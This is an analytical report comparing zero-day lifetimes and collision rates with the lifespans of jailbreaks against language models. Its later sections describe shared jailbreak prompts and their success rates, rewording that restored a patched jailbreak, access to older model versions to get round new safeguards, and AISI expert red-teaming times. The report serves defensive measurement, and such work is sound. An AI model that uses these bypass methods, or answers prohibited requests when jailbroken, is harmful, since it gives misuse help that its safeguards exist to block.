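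The other explanation is that Google fixed the flaws. A flaw that Google fixes after six weeks cannot receive a duplicate report in the third month, but it still counts in the denominator. This censoring problem affects any estimate of lifetimes, and Herr and colleagues don't correct for it. They describe their results as the share of flaws that someone rediscovers within a year, but they measured the share that someone rediscovers before the fix, so the 10.2% is a minimum.

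Fix times from later years allow a rough correction. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on AI systems that search for software flaws, gives a median of 50 days for Chrome to fix a flaw reported by an outsider in 2020 to 2023. If flaws were fixed at that pace in earlier years too, about 82% were still open on average during the first month and about 45% during the next two. The rate of second discoveries among open flaws would then be about 8% in the first month and 3% a month in the next two.

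So the rate does seem to fall, but by less than the raw figures suggest. If it stayed at 3% a month after that, about 36% of Chrome's flaws would have a second finder within a year. It probably keeps falling as the easier flaws drop out, so the true figure is likely between 10% and 36%. The fix times come from the wrong years, and this range is only a rough guide, but it is a better guide than either 10.2% or 58%.

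### Duplicates in 2026

All of these rates date from before large language models, the AI models behind chatbots, became good at finding flaws. The number of reports has since jumped. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in the CVE List, the standard public catalogue of known flaws, between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number of people and organisations credited with finding flaws rose from 3,987 to 10,326. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the 2026 entries name an AI system as the finder, but most entries don't mention any tool, so the real share could be much higher.

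Maintainers of open-source projects noticed duplicates at about the same time. Tarreau (2026), a developer who works on security reports for Linux, wrote in April that the security list for the kernel, the core of the operating system, was getting 5 to 10 reports a day. Two years earlier it had received two or three a week. Most of the new reports were correct. Every day, the list also received reports of the same bug from different people, which Tarreau said had "never happened before".

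He gave no rate, but one duplicate a day among 5 to 10 reports would mean that roughly 11% to 25% of the distinct flaws had a second report. Herr and colleagues found almost the same range for Chrome, Firefox and Android years earlier. The kernel's rate seems to have risen from nearly zero to a level that was already normal for popular products. Volume alone could explain much of the rise, because with about 20 times as many reports, each flaw is far more likely to be reported again.

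Later that month, in the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026) reported something similar from the cryptography team at the software company Red Hat. Several independent groups using language models had found the same flaws within the embargo, when the finder and the vendor keep a flaw secret while the vendor prepares a fix. Lang was supporting another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, who held that maintainers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, since anyone who asked the model a similar question would get a similar answer.

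Lang gave no rate either. The only figure in the thread came in May from Bagnall (2026), who works on Samba, free software for sharing files and printers between different operating systems. He wrote that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs had more than one report. Like Herr and colleagues' figure, his is a share of flaws, but it covers every severity, has no stated period and is a guess. A third is high, but Bugcrowd's rate for its second tier was already 28% in 2017.

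Bagnall added that each invalid report was invalid in a different way. If the models had been repeating one another's mistakes, the invalid reports should have matched too. The matches therefore seem to occur because some flaws are easy for a capable model to find.

ROI AI (2026), a company writing in the thread from its sales address, said it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate. The first person to report a flaw may never learn that someone else reported it later, which weakens this evidence. If a third of flaws have exactly two reports, a quarter of all reports are duplicates, and the chance of 12 reports in a row without one is about 3%. At the 2017 rate of 12.7%, it is about 24%. ROI AI's experience therefore fits the 2017 rate better than Samba's, but it covers a single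 project that may not have finished checking the reports.

According to Lbath and colleagues, in a case from October 2026, three parties reported within six weeks the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and someone tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers have since adopted the position Lang supported and ask people to treat bugs found with a language model as public.

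Duplicates would also increase if flaws took longer to fix, but this doesn't seem to be the main cause. The median time to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws and passes them to vendors, has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Chrome has become slightly faster at fixing flaws. Small projects may be different, because a flaw can be reported again for as long as it stays unfixed. By late 2026, or mid-2025 in one case, outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 25% of the flaws that three large AI-based programmes had sent them in bulk.

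### The Windows kernel test

Maintainers' impressions have a major weakness, because people overwhelmed with reports will notice every duplicate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*. They gave seven AI models the Windows version of 9 December 2025 and asked them to find flaws in 12 of its components. The models had the compiled program but no source code, hints or internet access. Each model had one attempt at each component, with the same limit on how much text it could produce. A finding counted only if it crashed a fresh copy of Windows, and if two models found the same flaw, it counted once for each of them.

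Kim and colleagues then tested the models' 248 findings on the September 2026 version of Windows and compared them with 228 flaws that Microsoft had fixed in those components in the meantime. These checks give several overlap rates.

| Count | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 58 of 228 fixed flaws | 25% | How much of what Microsoft fixed the models could also find |
| 138 of 248 findings | 56% | How many findings stopped working within nine months |
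| 110 of 248 findings | 44% | How many findings still worked after nine months |
| 16 of 70 distinct flaws that still worked | 23% | How often more than one model found the same surviving flaw |

The 25% overlap depends on how hard the models searched, so it is weak evidence against frequent collisions, even though the models missed 170 of the flaws that Microsoft fixed. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, found 73 flaws in the first two-thirds of its allowance and 43 more in the last third, so a larger allowance would very likely have raised the overlap. The overlap count is also slightly too high, because it includes fixes that stopped a finding from working without repairing the underlying flaw.

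The 44% needs even more care, because someone else may also have made a finding that still works. Microsoft may know about it and have decided that it can wait. The results by severity suggest this. In September, 50 of the 70 findings that could only crash the computer still worked, compared with only 10 of the 64 that could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges.

Those 64 findings are the most similar to the exploits in BUSBY's stockpile. In 48 of them, or 75%, a Microsoft update had repaired the flaw itself within nine months, so someone had very probably found it independently. BUSBY's first-year death rate implies about 16% over nine months. The comparison isn't exact, because RAND counted only flaws that became public, and the 64 findings count some flaws more than once because different models found them. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

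Some of the findings could have come from fixes in the models' training data instead of from independent discovery. Kim and colleagues compared the dates of the updates with the models' training and release dates, and concluded that this could affect at most 27 of the 248 findings. Microsoft also released its fixes unusually close together, with 171 of the 228 coming between July and September 2026. Much of the overlap may therefore reflect a few months in which Microsoft or outside researchers were searching the same components with similar tools.

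The study gives less support to Bachmeyer's claim that any model will give similar results to anyone who asks. Of the 70 distinct flaws that still worked, only 16 were found by more than one model. For 77 of the 110 surviving findings, another model had already looked at the function containing the flaw and never reported one there. A single model's results also varied between runs. When Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol many more times with various analysis tools, it found 76 further flaws that still worked, and 58 of those turned up in only one run.

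However, the surviving flaws are bound to be harder than average, because nine months of fixes had already removed many of the easier ones. The 138 findings that no longer worked were stopped by 58 fixes, or 2.4 findings per fix, compared with 1.6 findings per surviving flaw. One fix can stop several findings by the same model, so the higher ratio doesn't prove that the models agreed more often about the fixed flaws, but we would expect it if different models find the same easy flaws sooner than the same hard ones.

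### Whether the older rates still apply

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 count with reports from 2026, so there is no new rate to replace the old ones. The evidence suggests that the older rates are now too low for popular software that many people search for vulnerabilities with language models. Samba's rate of roughly a third is higher than all four of the 2017 rates, and the serious Windows findings stopped working several times faster than BUSBY's exploits. For such software, 10.8% to 21.9% is better treated as a minimum than as a typical range.

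The case is weaker for flaws that models cannot yet find. A skilled team that looks for subtle flaws by hand may still keep them for years, and RAND's data remain the best evidence about such teams. But people are finding even old, well-hidden flaws faster. In software where the flaws' ages are known, Lbath and colleagues found that people reported serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Without better tools, some of those flaws would probably have stayed in a private collection for many more years.

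Collision rates could fall again once models have found most of the flaws they can, since the rest will be harder to find. Some practitioners expect this soon, but there was no sign of it by October 2026 in the code that Lbath and colleagues could date.

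## Records of zero-days caught in use

BUSBY's records begin when someone found a flaw, and counts of duplicates begin when someone reported one, so neither gives the date of the first attack. To get that date, researchers have to work backwards from attacks that somebody eventually noticed.

### Searching old download records

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for zero-day attacks in data from the antivirus company Symantec, where they both worked. Some of its customers had agreed to share a log of every program file their computers downloaded, including those that looked harmless. The log began in February 2008 and covered 11 million computers and about 300 million different files.

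Antivirus software that recognises only known threats can't catch an attack on an unknown flaw, but the log still recorded the arrival of the attacker's file. Once the flaw was public and Symantec could recognise the file, Bilge and Dumitras could look up when it had first appeared. They worked in five steps:

1. They listed known flaws in Windows and Windows software, with the date each became public.
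2. They used Symantec's public descriptions of viruses and worms to find out which ones exploited each flaw.
3. From antivirus reports, they collected the fingerprints of the files that Symantec's products had identified as those viruses and worms. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's exact contents.
4. They searched the download log for these fingerprints and took the earliest match as the start of the attack.
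5. If that date came before the flaw became public, they counted the case as a zero-day attack.

One flaw in Adobe Reader, for example, became public on 14 December 2009, but a malicious file linked to it appears in the log on 15 March, 274 days earlier. Public databases dated the first exploit to the day after disclosure. Only three of the 11 million computers had received such a file by the time of disclosure.

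The search found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which had not previously been known as zero-days. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and an average of 312 days. For 14 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached at most 32 computers in the log, and for four they reached only one.

The dates that the paper lists for each flaw give a mean of 360 days and a median of 277 days, or about nine months, which don't match the published averages. The reason is unclear, but the difference is modest compared with the other uncertainties. The 312-day figure remains the standard one. Lbath and colleagues cite it in 2026, which suggests that nobody has repeated the measurement on a similar scale.

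### Why 312 days is probably too short

Bilge and Dumitras describe their durations as lower bounds, because an attack may have started before it first appeared in the log. The log did not cover most of the world's computers, so an attacker with few targets could work for months before reaching a computer it covered.

The search also relies on exact matches between files. The antivirus reports that supplied the fingerprints went back only to December 2009. If an attacker used one version of a file in 2008 and a different version later, the search might find only the later one. Most of the known zero-day exploits that the search missed were used by malware whose file changes from copy to copy. A developer searching old conversations for a reworded jailbreak has the same difficulty.

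The log also started too late to capture the beginning of some attacks. The ten flaws that became public in 2008 and 2009 had an average duration of 213 days, compared with 544 days for the eight that became public in 2010 and 2011. The log covered more time before the later flaws became public, which is a likelier explanation than attacks becoming two and a half times as long so quickly. Two of the 18 start dates fall in the first two weeks of February 2008, so those attacks could easily have begun before the log did.

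The sample also includes only flaws that had become public by the time of the study. It leaves out attacks that were still secret, which probably makes the average too low.

Other errors make the durations too long. The method assumes that every file with a given antivirus label contained the exploit. This is doubtful for the two attacks that seem to start in February 2008, because the labels for both flaws include some for whole families of worms, which could match versions of a worm that did not yet use the flaw. Without these two cases, the mean duration calculated from the listed dates falls from 360 to 333 days, and the median stays at 277.

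The end date is also too late for measuring undetected use. Bilge and Dumitras measured until each flaw became public, because they usually could not tell when the vendor had learned of it. They cite earlier research by Stefan Frei, who found that 80% of the flaws from 2007 had been discovered more than 30 days before disclosure. If vendors had similar notice of these 18, undetected use was often at least a month shorter than the measured durations.

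So each duration is a minimum for the time from first use to disclosure, as long as the file really contained the exploit, but it isn't strictly a minimum for undetected use. Press coverage missed this distinction. One headline listed in Dumitras's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* says that attacks circulate for ten months on average "before detection".

In the 11 newly identified cases, it was not generally known when the flaw became public that attackers were already using it. The same could happen with a jailbreak. A developer that blocks a technique reported by an outside tester may never learn that customers had been using it for months unless it also searches its logs.

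### What Project Zero's table records

Since May 2019, Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, has kept a public table of zero-days caught "in the wild", meaning in real attacks. The table starts with cases from 15 July 2014, the day Google announced the team, and covers only the kinds of product the team studies. It also includes some exploits that were discovered through leaks rather than caught in attacks, if it seems very likely that someone had used them.

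When Project Zero released the table, it reported that a new case had turned up every 17 days on average, and that vendors took an average of 15 days to patch a flaw under active attack. Neither number is a lifetime, though both are easy to mistake for one. The 17 days is the average gap between discoveries. About 1,770 days passed between July 2014 and May 2019, and dividing by 17 gives roughly the 100 cases in the table at the time.

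The 15-day figure is the time taken to fix a flaw. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Starts Tracking Zero-Days Exploited in the Wild*, the table lists when each flaw was discovered and when the vendor released a patch. It has no column for first use, so it can't be used to calculate how long a flaw was exploited before it was detected.

Even the discovery dates are incomplete, because Project Zero enters one only when the reporter gives an exact day. In a copy of the 2022 entries on ccinfo.nl, the first three rows have question marks in place of dates. Still, the 15-day average suggests that vendors patch faster when they know about an attack. Flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, most of which were not known to be under attack, typically took more than three months to patch.

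Investigators can sometimes date the first use in individual cases. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their operations. The attackers were exploiting at least one unknown flaw by 9 August 2025, and suspicious activity dated back to 10 July. In late September, executives at many companies received emails claiming that their data had been stolen. If Oracle learned of the flaw only around then, undetected use lasted about seven weeks, or eleven if the July activity was part of the attack. That is much shorter than 312 days, but extortionists have to reveal a theft to get paid, while spies try to stay hidden.

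### More attacks or better detection

The number of zero-days on record depends on how many zero-days attackers used and what share of them defenders caught. If attackers use 100 in a year and defenders catch 20%, the record contains 20. It would contain 40 if either attackers used 200 or defenders caught 40%. Project Zero calls the detection rate a key unknown in security. It also warns that each recorded case is a failure for the attacker, so the record is a poor guide to what successful attackers do.

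Google's researchers have published two series of yearly counts.

| Year | Project Zero's series | Google Threat Intelligence Group's series |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 22 (half a year's count, doubled) | |
| 2015 | 28 | |
| 2016 | 25 | |
| 2017 | 22 | |
| 2018 | 12 | |
| 2019 | 20 | |
| 2020 | 24, later revised to 25 | |
| 2021 | 58, later revised to 69 | |
| 2022 | 41 | |
| 2023 | | 100 |
| 2024 | | 78 |
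| 2025 | | 90 |

Maddie Stone, who wrote Project Zero's yearly reviews, judged that the industry was so bad at detecting zero-days that the 2019 data could not support significant conclusions. Eleven of that year's 20 cases were in Microsoft products, and only three were on phones. Stone thought this mostly reflected where people were able to look. Windows has had antivirus tools for longer than other platforms and lets outside companies install them, while Apple and Google restrict what security software can do on phones.

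The clearest example is Android, for which the table gained only one case between mid-2014 and the end of 2019. Researchers learned of that case from documents, not by catching the exploit. Yet phone exploits sold for at least twice as much as comparable desktop ones, so somebody was presumably using them.

The record also depended heavily on a few people. Clément Lecigne of Google's Threat Analysis Group received credit for seven of the 2019 cases and the security company Kaspersky for four, together more than half of the year's total. Without Lecigne's work, the count might have been a third lower even if attackers had done the same things.

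The count more than doubled, from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone attributes most of the rise to better detection and more disclosure, and there is good evidence for this. The number of people and organisations reporting cases rose from 10 to 20, and vendors found 17 cases in their own products, up from five in 2020. Apple and Android had also just started to say in their security notices when attackers were exploiting a flaw. Without that change, at least 12 of the 2021 cases would probably be missing from the table, because the people who reported them were anonymous. Those 12 cases make up more than a third of the rise.

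*The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) gives the 2021 total as 69, so the first count had missed at least 11 cases. Stone also reports that the work had moved from Project Zero to the Threat Analysis Group. Google's Threat Intelligence Group now produces the yearly counts, and Charrier and colleagues there recorded 90 zero-days for 2025.

The two series can't be joined to show a trend. Charrier and colleagues say the yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years, but Stone's figure for 2022 was 41, so the later series must include cases that hers left out. Detection also remains a problem. The 2025 total includes 14 flaws in edge devices, such as routers and security appliances that connect an organisation to the internet. Charrier and colleagues think this is an undercount because most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an attack. They also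 recorded fewer attacks on browsers, and suggest both that browsers have become harder to attack and that attackers have become better at hiding.

The Symantec study allows a rough estimate of how much a record like this can miss. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) reports that Symantec's analysts had listed 43 zero-days for 2008 to 2011. Bilge and Dumitras's 2012 paper gives the total as 31, but its yearly figures add up to 43. Of the 18 flaws that the backward search found, seven (39%) were already known as zero-days. If people had noticed the same share of all zero-days in those years, the 43 known cases would imply about 110 in total.

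This is a rough guide, because the search could detect only some kinds of attack, and neither list includes flaws that stayed secret throughout. But it fits with Bilge and Dumitras's suggestion that there were perhaps more than twice as many zero-day attacks as people had thought.

A developer's list of known jailbreaks has the same problem. If the list doubles after the developer installs a better classifier, that isn't evidence that attacks have doubled.

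### When a new zero-day is a variant of an old one

Counting zero-days also requires a rule for when two flaws are different. Stone, in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that six of the 24 zero-days detected that year were closely related to flaws that were already public. She doubted that attackers had used one of the six, a flaw in Firefox, but kept it in the count because Mozilla had said they had.

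Some of the changes were tiny. In 2019, attackers exploited a Windows flaw that let them misuse the program that handles printing by sending it a certain type of message. The 2020 version worked in almost the same way with a different message type. Between December 2018 and January 2020, one attacker used the same method to exploit four closely related flaws in Internet Explorer. Microsoft's fix for the second did not work at all, and the original test code still triggered the flaw.

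The Internet Explorer attacks count as four zero-days, each with its own start and end, if each flaw is counted separately. But the attacker kept finding ways to do the same thing for at least 13 months after the first discovery. Counting variants as new flaws raises the number of cases and lowers the average lifetime, even though the attacker may have lost very little access.

A developer can likewise count each jailbreak prompt separately or treat all the prompts that use one technique as a single case. Counting prompts separately is suited to measuring how quickly the developer blocks what it sees. To work out how long people have been getting prohibited help, the developer should date the technique from its earliest known prompt, even if it blocked that prompt long ago.

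Variants made up a larger share in 2022, when Stone classed 17 of 41 zero-days (41%) as variants of previously reported flaws. With so few cases, the rise from 25% could easily be chance, but both shares are high enough to affect any count of zero-days. More than 20% of the 2022 zero-days were variants of ones that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021, so catching one attack often didn't stop similar ones.

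Fixing a flaw can also hide that attackers were using it. Two outside researchers reported a flaw in Chrome, and Google patched it in November 2019 without knowing of any attacks. Three months later, Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero discovered that attackers had exploited it, possibly since before the patch. He then examined the patch and found that an attacker could get around it by changing a couple of lines of code.

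Stone's review of 2022 also mentions more frequent reports of different attackers using the same flaw. Clary had criticised RAND's study for lacking this kind of evidence. Stone gives no rate, though, and attackers may share or buy exploits instead of finding them independently.

### Which software figures come closest to undetected use

Another widely quoted figure, the mean time to exploit, does use the date of the first known attack, counting the days to it from the patch's release. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, according to Lbath and colleagues. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* reports an estimated −7 days for 2025, which means that attacks started on average a week before the patch.

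The mean of −7 days combines zero-days with flaws that attackers first used after the patch, so it doesn't show that zero-days typically go undetected for a week. If attackers started using half of the flaws 24 days before the patch and the other half 10 days after it, the mean would also be −7.

The table ranks the main software measurements by how closely their interval matches undetected use, starting with the closest.

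| Source | Interval measured | Result | Main mismatch with undetected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitras | First known use to public disclosure | Mean of 312 days | First use may be earlier, and the vendor may have known before disclosure |
| RAND | Discovery by a secret holder to public disclosure | Mean of 6.9 years | Includes time when nobody was using the exploit |
| Google Cloud | Patch to first known use | Mean of −7 days | Includes flaws that attackers first used after the patch |
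| Herr and colleagues | First report to second report, before the fix | 6.9% of Chrome flaws within a month | Starts when undetected use has ended |
| Project Zero | Discovery to patch | Mean of 15 days | Starts when undetected use has ended |

The two sources at the top seem to differ by a factor of eight, but much of the gap is there because only RAND's average accounts for exploits that were still alive. The BUSBY exploits that had died lasted about 2.3 years on average, less than three times the other source's average of 312 days.

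The rest of the gap has several plausible causes. Some of BUSBY's exploits may have gone unused for years. Symantec's log went back only to 2008, so it could not have shown an attack that lasted as long as BUSBY's oldest exploits had stayed secret. Bilge and Dumitras could also find only attacks that had reached ordinary customers' computers, while BUSBY's government customers could use its exploits on a few targets and leave very little evidence.

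## What has been observed of jailbreaks themselves

Software records include some first-use dates, such as the ones Bilge and Dumitras found in Symantec's logs. Published evidence on jailbreaks hardly ever includes them. Researchers have mostly measured how long jailbreak prompts circulate online and how many hours an expert needs to find a new one.

### Prompts that people shared in 2023

A frequently quoted figure for the life of a jailbreak is 240 days. It comes from a collection of 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. The researchers searched 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Most of the prompts were probably for models that are now long out of date. On FlowGPT, a site that asks people to name the model each prompt is for, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at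 its launch.

The researchers sorted the prompts into 131 groups with similar wording. Each group is a rough stand-in for a technique, although two prompts that use the same technique in different words can end up in different groups. They then took five prompts from each of 11 large groups, including the earliest and the latest, and tested all 55 on six models. GPT-4 wrote the test questions, 30 for each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. The researchers tried each prompt with each question five times, making 107,250 requests per model. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question instead of refusing or merely describing the topic.

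| Questions | Success with no jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all areas | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4, all areas | 44% | 69% | 99.9% |
| GPT-3.5, illegal activity only | 5% | 52% | 100% |

The success rate without a jailbreak is high because the models answered most questions in some areas, such as political lobbying and legal advice. The jailbreak prompts raised the success rate far more for questions about illegal activity, which GPT-3.5 normally refused.

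Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which makes them close to universal jailbreaks. The earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

### What the 240 days measure

The 240 days measure how long the prompts circulated publicly, not how long they went undetected, because OpenAI could read the same forums as everyone else. The most widely shared group of prompts first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants turned up in other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. OpenAI very probably knew about prompts like these long before 240 days had passed. Undetected use can also begin before public circulation, since someone may use a prompt privately for weeks before posting it. And a post can stay online after everyone has stopped using the prompt.

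The tests also don't show that the prompt worked throughout the 240 days. To make the work repeatable, the researchers used fixed versions of the models, GPT-3.5 from 1 March 2023 and GPT-4 from 14 March. A prompt that appeared in the autumn and succeeds on a March version may never have worked on the version most customers were using by then.

The 240-day figure is the prompts' age when they were observed, like the ages of the 64 BUSBY exploits that were still secret when RAND stopped counting. People sometimes describe it as the time OpenAI took to patch the prompts, but nothing is known to have happened on day 240.

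The closest thing to a patch date comes from a separate test, in which the researchers tried the prompts on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. They also tried another 129 prompts, chosen at random from the smaller groups.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average of the 55 prompts | Best of the 55 | Average of the other 129 | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
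| 13 June 2023 | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. The model refused even to work out 1 + 1 when the question came with one of these prompts, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had quietly added a safeguard against jailbreak attempts.

If they were right, OpenAI had noticed this kind of prompt by 6 November 2023, 302 days after the oldest group first appeared on Reddit. Counted from the first known post, 302 days is an upper limit on undetected use, but a very loose one, because a developer can know about a jailbreak for months before it has a working safeguard.

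Most of the prompts stopped working in the same five-month period, whatever their age. One posted on 8 January was 156 days old on the date of the June version and 302 days old on that of the November version. One posted on 28 May was 16 and 162 days old on those dates. The usual estimate of a constant hazard treats jailbreaks as ending independently of each other, so it fits this pattern badly.

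The November change didn't stop the techniques from working either. Rewording the best prompt raised its success rate from 48% to between 52% and 86%, depending on the method, and typically outperformed the original wording in fewer than ten attempts. Three of the 129 prompts from smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time without rewording.

People could also keep using the March version instead of the November one. Some of the prompts tested on the March version first appeared in December 2023, so OpenAI must still have been running it then. A developer that blocks a jailbreak on its newest model therefore has to block it on every older model that customers can still choose, or people can switch to one of those for the same harmful use.

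### How long techniques stay in circulation

About 91% of the groups of similar prompts in the collection had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups lasted 42 days on average from first appearance to last. The 11 large groups lasted between 68 and 280 days, with a median of 224. New posts from three of them were still appearing in December 2023, when the collection ended, so those three may have lasted longer than recorded.

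The researchers suggest that effective prompts spread and inspire variants, while others soon vanish. But larger groups would last longer even if their prompts were no better. Two prompts that appear at random times within a year are four months apart on average, while the first and last of 20 are almost 11 months apart. The test results also provide little evidence that the small groups failed because their prompts were weak. On the March version, their prompts succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the large groups' prompts, and 16 of the small groups' 129 prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time.

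A prompt that disappears from forums may also still be in private use. The figures of 42 days for a typical jailbreak and 224 days for a good one are therefore poor estimates of how long they last.

The records of individual accounts may be more useful. The researchers found 28 accounts that had worked on jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days. The most prolific, a Discord account, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, about one a week, and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Even if each prompt worked only briefly, the account's owner may have had working access for most of that time, much like the Internet Explorer attacker.

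### One technique that stayed on Discord

One observation in the collection resembles RAND's private lifetime. A group of prompts that the researchers called "Anarchy" first appeared on Discord on 3 April 2023. The prompts took 109 days to reach the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay seems to have been deliberate, because the people sharing them asked others not to post them on public platforms, where they might attract attention.

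The technique stayed private for at least 109 days, if its first appearance on a website counts as the date it became public. RAND's average was 23 times as long for exploits that BUSBY found itself and almost five times as long for purchased exploits. We would expect a shorter lifetime for a secret held by a chat group whose members had little to lose by sharing it.

It is still a single case, and it was only loosely private, since the researchers got into the Discord servers and OpenAI's staff presumably could have done the same. The delay can be measured only because the technique eventually leaked. A group that kept its prompts to itself for the whole year would have no leak date, and one that never used any of the 14 sources would not be in the collection.

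Over the year, jailbreak prompts in the collection increasingly moved from online communities such as Reddit and Discord to prompt-sharing websites, which are generally easier for outsiders to search than a Discord server. Several of the later groups appeared mainly on those websites. Despite the case above, then, the collection doesn't show jailbreaks moving from public channels to private ones. A developer could have found many of these prompts by looking, but we can't tell from a public collection how many jailbreaks it would have missed.

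### How long it takes to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tested more than 30 AI systems, measures the effort needed to find a jailbreak. Its testers pose as attackers and try to develop a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the testers had succeeded on every system they had tested.

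The best-known result compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers to prohibited questions about biology from the first model, while it took more than seven hours with the second. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives further comparisons. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, adds a result from 2026.

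| What AISI tested | Expert time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, earlier model | 10 minutes | AISI |
| Biological misuse, model released six months later | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| Biological misuse, one model | About 5 hours | Davies |
| Other harmful requests, same model | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes to 5 hours | Davies |
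| Cyber misuse, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | OpenAI |

All of these times cover work done before a jailbreak exists, so they don't measure any part of its lifetime. They matter for the rate at which new jailbreaks come into use, which is the other half of the calculation. If each jailbreak took seven hours to find, two experts each working one day a month could supply the two new jailbreaks a month in the earlier example, as long as new ones didn't get harder to find.

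Much of the jump from 10 minutes to seven hours may have come from blocking attacks that were already public. The tester used a public attack on the first model but had to develop a new one for the second. Blocking known attacks is still real progress, because most people who want a jailbreak will copy one if they can.

The sample is also tiny. If an expert has a constant chance per hour of finding a jailbreak, a single success after seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. Under the same assumption, the second of two equally hard models would take at least 42 times as long to break as the first about once in 43 tries. The second model was therefore probably harder to break, but the figure of "40 times harder" is imprecise. AISI also chose this pair to illustrate progress, and Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric".

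The times probably understate the effort an ordinary attacker would need. AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. It is also unclear from AISI's published figures whether its testers risked account bans, as customers do. But an attacker who needs only a few answers doesn't need a universal jailbreak.

Even so, software exploits took much longer. BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had already found into a working exploit, whereas AISI's hours cover both finding the technique and making it work. The 22 days are calendar days, not working hours, but even part-time work over that period would come to much more than seven hours. A jailbreak's finder has therefore done less work and has less reason to protect the secret.

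Variation between categories also matters for undetected use. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 30 times as long to find as one for other harmful requests. A developer that used the biological figure for all its safeguards would greatly underestimate how many jailbreaks people could find in other categories.

The GPT-5.5 result is a sign that strong protection has spread beyond biology. AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long, multi-step tasks. With only one observation of each, the difference between six hours here and seven in the earlier biological test is not meaningful.

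OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't check the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem. There was therefore no independent confirmation that the fix had worked, even though a government team had found and reported the jailbreak.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model, refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates can't be converted into hours of effort, because someone who fails with one jailbreak can try another.

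OpenAI also checks that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. These checks should stop many known jailbreaks from working on a new model, but they can't cover jailbreaks that nobody at the company has noticed, which are the ones that matter for undetected use.

### Competitions, outside testers and duplicates

AISI ran a public competition with Gray Swan AI, a security company, in which people attacked a range of models. A model's general ability was only weakly linked to its resistance to attack. Scores on a hard science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies concludes that safeguards have improved mainly because companies invested in them, rather than because models became more intelligent.

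It is risky to extrapolate from one developer's models to another's. An expert may need minutes to break one model and hours to break another that is equally capable, and there is no reason to expect jailbreaks of the two to go unnoticed for the same length of time.

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had outside experts try to break its cyber safeguards, and it reports that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks verified in these campaigns. OpenAI used the campaigns to improve the safeguards, so we would expect a high blocking rate against the same jailbreaks. That rate tests whether the repairs worked, but gives little indication of how many other jailbreaks the experts would have found with more time.

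OpenAI's account of the cyber campaigns does not give the number of testers, hours or duplicate submissions. The number of duplicates would be the most useful of these, because it is the closest equivalent to the software collision rates that Herr and colleagues measured.

Developers that pay outsiders to report jailbreaks are well placed to count duplicates, because they receive dated reports from many people about the same model and usually have to decide which came first before paying. To count duplicates, they would also have to decide when two differently worded prompts use the same technique. This is harder than matching two reports of a software flaw, which usually point to the same lines of code.

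The 2023 collection can't fill this gap. On average, 24 accounts shared each large group of prompts, but most of them probably copied the prompts from others, so counting them as independent finders would give a collision rate that is far too high.

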